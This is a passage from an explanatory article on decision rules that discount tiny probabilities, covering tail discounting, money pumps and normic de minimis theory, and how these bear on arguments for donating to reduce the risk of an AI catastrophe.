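Option B pays at least as much as A in every state and $90 more in state 2. Under A, the $100 prize has a probability of 1%, so the agent drops it. This leaves a 50% chance of $10 out of the remaining 99%, worth about $5.05. Under B, the $100 prize has a probability of 2%, which is still below the threshold. Dropping it leaves a 49% chance of $10 out of 98%, worth exactly $5, so she prefers A. Raising the prize in state 2 from $10 to $100 lowers the option's calculated value, because it replaces a prize that counts with one that is too improbable to count. The two values are not tied, so the tie-breaking rule does not apply.

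The agent could instead ignore improbable states of the world, which are the same for both options. She then ignores states 2 and 3, finds the options tied, and correctly chooses B because it has the higher expected utility. But ignoring states can make her preferences circular. Suppose she ignores states with a probability below 2%, and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, option B always pays $10, and option C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise. She prefers A to B because a 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count. She prefers B to C because she ignores the 1% chance of $1,000 and compares $10 with $1. Yet she also prefers C to A. These options pay the same on 1 but not on 2, so she treats the two numbers as separate states, ignores both, and compares $1 with nothing.

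If she divides up the states for all three options together, she ignores 1 and 2 throughout and chooses B. But then removing C, which she wasn't going to choose, makes her switch from B to A.

### Tail discounting

Kosonen thinks tail discounting, a rule that Beckstead and Thomas discuss, is a better version. The agent lists an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and removes probability equal to the threshold from each end. She then divides the remaining probabilities by their total and calculates the expected utility. If options tie, she compares their ordinary expected utilities.

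With a threshold of 3%, the agent in the four-state example removes the worst 3% and the best 3% from each option. For option A, the best 3% is the 1% chance of $100 plus two percentage points of the chance of $10. For option B, it is the 2% chance of $100 plus one percentage point of the chance of $10. Both options are left with a 48% chance of $10 out of the remaining 94%, worth about $5.11. Under the tie-breaking rule, the agent then chooses B, whose ordinary expected utility is 6.9, compared with 6 for A. Raising a prize can no longer make an option worse, because the agent still counts the larger prize as at least as good as the smaller one when measuring the tail.

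The method also treats the first two commanders almost alike. The worst 0.3% of outcomes covers most of the 0.4% chance of an accident, whether or not the agent divides the accidents into two kinds. Each commander is left with about a 0.1% chance of killing roughly 100 people. Dividing an outcome into finer ones doesn't move it into the tail, so the method can also handle a shuffled pack of cards.

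But tail discounting doesn't always protect against the mugger. Suppose someone thinks she has a 5% chance of a happy life in heaven even longer than the one the mugger promises. His promised outcome then falls outside the top 3% of her possible futures, so she counts the tiny additional chance of it that he provides. Kosonen describes variants that avoid this by using only the gains and losses an option adds to a baseline, such as doing nothing.

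### The violation of Independence and the money pump

Even tail discounting violates Independence, because mixing two options with the same third one can reverse the agent's preference between them. With a threshold of 1%, an agent would prefer a 1.5% chance of a prize worth 1,000 units to a certain good worth 1 unit. If the agent receives either option only when a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, the chances fall to 0.75% and 50%. The agent then ignores the chance of the larger prize, because it is below the threshold, and prefers the chance of the smaller good.

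| Option | Ordinary expected utility | Value under tail discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% chance of 1,000 units | 15 | 5.1 |
| 1 unit for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75% chance of 1,000 units | 7.5 | 0 |
| 50% chance of 1 unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

She prefers the vast prize in the first comparison and the modest good in the second. A larger prize wouldn't change the second preference, because a 0.75% chance lies entirely within the tail. Simple discounting gives the same two preferences.

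Kosonen uses this reversal to build a money pump, following a design by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. With the numbers above, it works as follows:

1. The agent has a ticket that pays 1 unit if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.
2. Before the toss, a dealer offers to make no further offers if she pays him 0.1 units.
3. If she refuses and the coin lands heads, he will offer her a 1.5% chance of 1,000 units in exchange for her 1 unit.

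She can predict that she would accept the later exchange, because she values the 1.5% chance at 5.1. Refusing to pay now therefore amounts to taking a 0.75% chance of the vast prize, and she values that chance at nothing. Paying leaves her with her ticket minus the fee, which is worth 0.4, so she pays. But she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers, so she ends up 0.1 units worse off whichever way the coin lands.

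Kosonen notes that the reply Smith and Monton gave to Isaacs doesn't help here. That reply concerns an agent who repeats similar choices without considering the whole series, but this agent loses money because she looks ahead.

She could try to avoid the loss by resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. She would plan to refuse both offers and, if the coin landed heads, keep her 1 unit even though she would then prefer the 1.5% chance. Kosonen accepts that this is tolerable when only gains are at stake, but gives a version with losses in which it is not. An agent with a threshold of 1% has a 98% chance of winning $1. In the other 2% of cases, she must choose between leaving with nothing and tossing a coin to win $1 or lose $1,000,000.

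If she plans to toss the coin, her overall chance of losing $1,000,000 is 1%, which tail discounting removes. That plan is worth $1, while the plan to leave with nothing is worth only about $0.99. A resolute agent therefore plans to toss the coin and, if the 2% case arises, takes an even chance of losing $1,000,000 to win a dollar. She would do the same if the possible loss were a trillion dollars. Kosonen concludes that no reasonable view recommends this.

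Giving up resolute choice doesn't remove the problem, because the agent would still commit herself to the coin toss in advance if she could. A defender might reply that we can call this commitment irrational only by assuming that her original preference was irrational. That is partly right, but the original preference is hard to defend even without the money pump, because she accepts a 1% chance of an unlimited loss in return for a 1% chance of one more dollar.

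Another strategy is self-regulation, in which the agent avoids any choice that could lead her, by her own later preferences, to follow a plan she would not pick from all those available at the start. This helps some people with circular preferences, but it gives no guidance in the dealer's game. Her favourite plan is to refuse both offers. Paying the fee leads to a worse plan, but so does refusing it, since she would later accept the exchange. Self-regulation therefore doesn't rule out paying.

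She could adopt a narrower rule against paying for what she could keep for free. This stops her from paying the dealer, but it leaves her with the 0.75% chance of the vast prize, which she considers worse than paying. The dealer can also get around the rule by offering a ticket that differs very slightly from hers. The rule doesn't apply to a different ticket, so she pays and loses almost as much as before.

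Russell and Isaacs used St. Petersburg tickets to show that fanatics with unbounded utilities face money pumps too. The dealer's game is therefore a weak reason to prefer fanaticism to discounting. It is a stronger reason to favour bounded utility, which avoids fanaticism without giving up Independence.

### Martin Smith's non-probabilistic test

Martin Smith, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, avoids a probability threshold. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2024), he proposes that an agent may ignore a possibility if it would be sufficiently abnormal in a "normic" sense, meaning that, given her evidence, its occurrence would require much more explanation than its absence. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that his theory permits dominated choices and lets people ignore both risks they could cheaply prevent and very severe dangers, such as high levels of radioactive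 radon gas in building materials. Martin Smith's reply, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, uses ordinary expected utility to break ties, which excludes dominated choices. He answers the other two objections by arguing that abnormality depends on evidence. If someone knows only that radon levels are low on average, a high level wouldn't require special explanation, but it would after a clean test of the materials. He thinks that someone with no symptoms of a treatable illness such as Lyme disease, and no known exposure to it, may reasonably ignore the possibility of having it when booking a trip. He also accepts that people may sometimes ignore even extreme dangers, such as the possibility that a drive to the shops will injure a diplomat and set off a nuclear war. Tie-breaking gives limited protection in such cases, because a saving of one cent is enough to favour the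 more dangerous route.

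## What ignoring tiny probabilities means for arguments about AI risk

Some philosophers think reducing the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is better than almost anything else a donor could do with her money, even if she can reduce it only very slightly. Kosonen argues in the last chapter of her thesis that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't avoid this conclusion.

Nicholas Smith's general principle, Rationally Negligible Probabilities (RNP), can't by itself settle whether to ignore a tiny probability of AI catastrophe, because it never justifies ignoring an outcome of a finite lottery. The dispute is about stronger rules that set a specific threshold, such as Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion.

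### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI may cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential.
2. If humanity avoids such a catastrophe, a vast number of people may live good lives in the future.
3. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility, and future lives count as much as present ones.
4. Some action available now would make the catastrophe slightly less likely.

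If the future is large enough, that action is better than one with a smaller but more certain benefit. Kosonen's example is a donor called Shivani, who has $10,000. She could save about 2.5 lives by paying for malaria nets. She could also give to AI safety, where Kosonen uses deliberately cautious figures: a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 100 years, which $1 billion of spending would cut by a hundredth. Shivani's gift is a hundred-thousandth of that sum, so it lowers the probability of catastrophe by

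0.001 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 10^−10, or 1 in 10 billion.

If humanity lasts another 87,000 years at a population of 11 billion, about 12 trillion people have yet to live. The gift to AI safety then saves 1,200 lives in expectation. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, cites Nick Bostrom's much larger estimate of at least 10^52 future lives in digital form, which would make even a 10^−30 cut in the risk worth 10^22 lives.

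In Shivani's calculation, the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and the probability that her gift prevents one is 1 in 10 billion. A threshold could exclude the second probability without excluding the first.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025), the survey used four differently worded questions about outcomes similar to extinction, one of which was worded "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% on three of the questions and 10% on the other.

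A probability of 5% is 500 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and 100 trillion times Monton's. It even exceeds Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1/64. So anyone who accepts the estimate can't dismiss the catastrophe as too improbable to consider.

A researcher can give a high estimate of the chance of extinction, such as 5%, and still worry more about something else. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom were not preoccupied with existential risk.

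Sceptics doubt that such estimates rest on enough evidence. The philosopher Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, even if most credible models of the future imply low stakes. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, and replies that a strong and initially implausible claim needs extensive argument before it deserves even a modest probability. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* extends the doubt to government decisions.

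Estimates may also be biased upwards. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) appeals to the optimizer's curse. When people rank causes by uncertain estimates, the causes at the top tend to be those with the largest overestimates. If a 5% estimate were 50,000 times too high, the true risk would be one in a million, which is below Buffon's threshold but still 2 billion times Monton's. The sceptic's case therefore depends much more on the evidence for the estimate than on any rule about small probabilities.

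Even a well-supported high estimate can weaken the argument, because a species that faces a high risk every century probably won't last long. Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning in *High Risk, Low Reward* to challenge the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In Kosonen's simple model, the risk is the same in every century, so cutting this century's risk by some fraction is worth only that fraction of one century of human life (about 14 billion lives). Shivani's gift cuts the AI risk by 1 in 10 million, so it is worth at most about 1,400 lives, however small the risk per century. This is far from astronomical, but it can still be much more than the 2.5 lives that malaria nets would save. The value can be much higher if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries are safe, but Thorstad thinks this is probably false.

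### How likely is one gift to prevent it?

Whether a donor may ignore her small chance of preventing a catastrophe depends on what she discounts. If she ignores improbable outcomes, she asks how likely the catastrophe is, and a 1 in 1,000 chance is above most thresholds. She could get below the threshold by dividing extinction into separate outcomes, each less likely, such as extinction at one o'clock and extinction at two o'clock, but Kosonen thinks no acceptable rule would let her dismiss a large risk that way.

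Under tail discounting, extinction still matters even if its probability is tiny. The rule removes only the best and worst possibilities, and extinction is probably neither, because a future with more suffering than happiness would be worse, a flourishing one would be better, and neither is very unlikely.

The rule might still exclude the best futures from consideration, such as those with space settlement or digital minds. Kosonen calculates how long humanity would have to last on Earth, on average, for a donation to each cause to do more good than one to malaria nets if those futures are ignored. The required average is about 265 years for AI safety, 900,000 years for preventing pandemics and 600 million years for detecting asteroids. Discounting tiny probabilities may therefore change which risks a donor should work on, even if it doesn't change her concern for the far future.

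Ignoring improbable states of the world has a different result. Shivani can divide the possibilities into three states: an AI catastrophe happens whatever she does, it happens unless she donates to prevent it, or it doesn't happen either way. That donation matters only in the second state, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. If she ignores that state, donating to malaria nets is better.

The threshold still matters, as Kosonen's figures show:

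| Action | Chance of preventing a catastrophe | Above Buffon's threshold? | Above Monton's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | No | Yes |
| $10,000 for pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | No | Yes |
| $10,000 for asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | No | No |

With Monton's threshold, Shivani can ignore her chance of preventing an asteroid strike but not her chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. She needs a much higher threshold to dismiss the argument about AI.

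Ignoring states can also make a choice depend on options that the agent won't take, as in the example of the random-number machine. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and Shivani ignores states with a probability below 2%. She prefers an AI safety programme that lowers the risk to 3% over a malaria charity that saves two lives now. She is then offered a mixed programme that lowers the risk to 4% and saves one life now.

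If she compares all three together, the two-point difference splits into two states of one point each. She ignores both and chooses the charity, so adding a second way to reduce the risk leads her to choose neither.

### The asteroid case

Kosonen also has a more general reply to donors who ignore their own small chance of making a difference. In the example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems could be fired at it, each with a tiny chance of success and a small downside to using it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But if each operator ignores her own tiny chance of success, she considers only the downside, so nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

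Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, discusses a numerical example from Chappell. A billion missiles each have an independent one-in-a-billion chance of saving the Earth, and everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million. Nobody launches a missile, even though launching all of them would give a 63% chance of saving the Earth.

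The operators could avoid this by judging their actions together and asking whether the group has an appreciable chance of success. This extends Smith's reply to Isaacs from one person's similar choices over time to the choices of different people. If people should judge their actions together, Kosonen argues, Shivani and other donors can't ignore their combined effect on AI risk. If they shouldn't, discounting is implausible because it leads to disaster in the asteroid case. She concludes that discounting doesn't undermine concern for the far future in either case.

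The first half of the dilemma is weaker for AI than for the asteroid. By Kosonen's figures, even spending $1 billion has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which Buffon would still ignore. If the risk is the survey's 5% instead of 0.1%, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000, which he would have to count. The missiles' chances of success are also independent, while the success of different AI safety projects may depend on the same unknown facts. Kosonen notes that independence matters, because a crowd of people who all pay Pascal's mugger is hardly more likely to get a reward than one person is, since every reward depends on whether the mugger has magical powers.

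Judging actions together creates its own problems. A missile operator's decision then depends on how many others face the same choice, even if they are on distant planets and can't affect her missile, and she may have no idea how many there are. She must also decide who belongs to the group. If she leaves some people out, she and they can still bring about a disaster that they could have prevented together. If she includes everyone, she may never be able to ignore a small probability.

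Evidential decision theory is one way to choose the group. It evaluates an act partly by what it indicates about other things, including the choices of similar people. An operator who fires gains evidence that others like her will fire too. But this helps only if the others are similar enough to her, so an operator who thinks differently from the rest still has no reason to fire.

### Small chances and poor evidence

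Clatterbuck distinguishes two reasons for rounding a small probability down to zero. One is that the probability is small, even if the agent knows it exactly, as with the chance that a fair coin first lands heads on toss 100. The other is that her evidence is too coarse to fix the probability. Someone may say that a mugger has a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping his promise, but she has no evidence that distinguishes that figure from one in 10 billion, just as a carpenter whose ruler shows only whole centimetres can't tell whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide.

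Clatterbuck defends the second reason and leaves the first open. Her proposal also helps with a gap in Smith's argument from tolerance, which shows at most that some tolerance exists, not how wide it should be. If the tolerance is as wide as the imprecision in the evidence, that imprecision gives a reason for its width.

Poor evidence isn't always enough to justify rounding a tiny probability down to zero. Suppose we know only that a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is between zero and 1 in 900 million. Clatterbuck thinks it would be reckless to treat the chance as zero, because wasting a missile is much less serious than losing the Earth. Rounding down is more reasonable when some improbable outcomes favour an action and others count against it. For example, the missile might stop the asteroid, but a terrorist might steal it and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

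She applies this to AI without claiming that the risk of an AI catastrophe is tiny. A donor who counts the chance that a project will prevent a catastrophe must also count the chance that it will hasten one. If these chances are 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 12 billion, the gift lowers the risk by 1 in 60 billion; if they are reversed, it raises the risk by the same amount. A donor is unlikely to have evidence precise enough to tell these cases apart, and so has a reason to ignore both chances without relying on a fixed threshold.

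This permission to round down may be too generous. Clatterbuck acknowledges that an agent who always takes seriously some model in which the probability is zero may always be able to round down to zero. Whether the agent should do so then depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### Long shots and muggings

Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* doesn't discuss AI, but it proposes a test that could separate a worthwhile long shot from a mugging. Under this test, an agent may ignore an outcome if it could occur only under models of the world that she scarcely believes. In one of his examples, a warlord's medicine depends on snow in Los Angeles. Such snow is very unlikely, but it fits the agent's picture of how the world works, whereas a mugger with magical powers does not.

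Smith first tried measuring how far an outcome departs from the agent's picture of the world, but this fails when she is torn between two theories. If she gives each a probability of 49%, the predictions of each may look absurd according to the other. She could then ignore both sets of predictions and base her decision entirely on a third theory to which she gives only 2%. His final test avoids this by taking into account any outcome that follows from a model she takes seriously.

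By that test, an AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% can't dismiss the catastrophe as outlandish. If she also has a credible account of how safety research helps, donating to it resembles the bet on snow. Someone who gives almost no credence to any model in which AI ends humanity may treat the same donation like the mugger's offer. The test therefore doesn't settle their dispute, which is still about the evidence.

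### Small differences in probability

Tarsney, who mentions AI only in passing, thinks that comparisons with Pascal's mugger misrepresent most real choices. A donor can only slightly lower the probability of extinction, say from 50% to just under 50%. Neither extinction nor survival has a tiny probability, whether or not she donates, so tail discounting can give her as strong a reason to donate as ordinary expected utility does.

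To reject every such long shot, she would need a rule that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability, whatever the stakes. Tarsney proves that this leads to circular preferences, provided that any outcome can be improved. Suppose the sure improvement is one happy day and the small shift is 1 in 1,000:

1. A wheel has 1,000 equally likely slots, and each pays 1,001 happy days.
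2. A trade adds one day to every slot but removes 1,001 days from the first. The agent accepts, because she gets a sure improvement and the loss affects only one slot in a thousand.
3. She accepts the same trade for the second slot, and then for each of the others.
4. After 1,000 trades, every slot pays 1,000 days. She has exchanged a certain 1,001 days for a certain 1,000.

A smaller threshold makes the circle of preferences longer. An agent who ignores only differences below 10^−15 would need at least 10^15 steps to complete it, so she would be hard to exploit. Tarsney still considers circular preferences a very serious drawback.

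His argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs Completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two lotteries. He is inclined to reject that axiom, so he doesn't conclude that everyone must pursue long shots. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some lotteries unranked. An agent with no settled preference can take the sure improvement each time until her earlier choices commit her to refusing, which in the wheel example happens at the last trade. A donor could rationally choose malaria nets over AI safety, but she couldn't make it a rule to do so whenever her effect on the risk was small enough.
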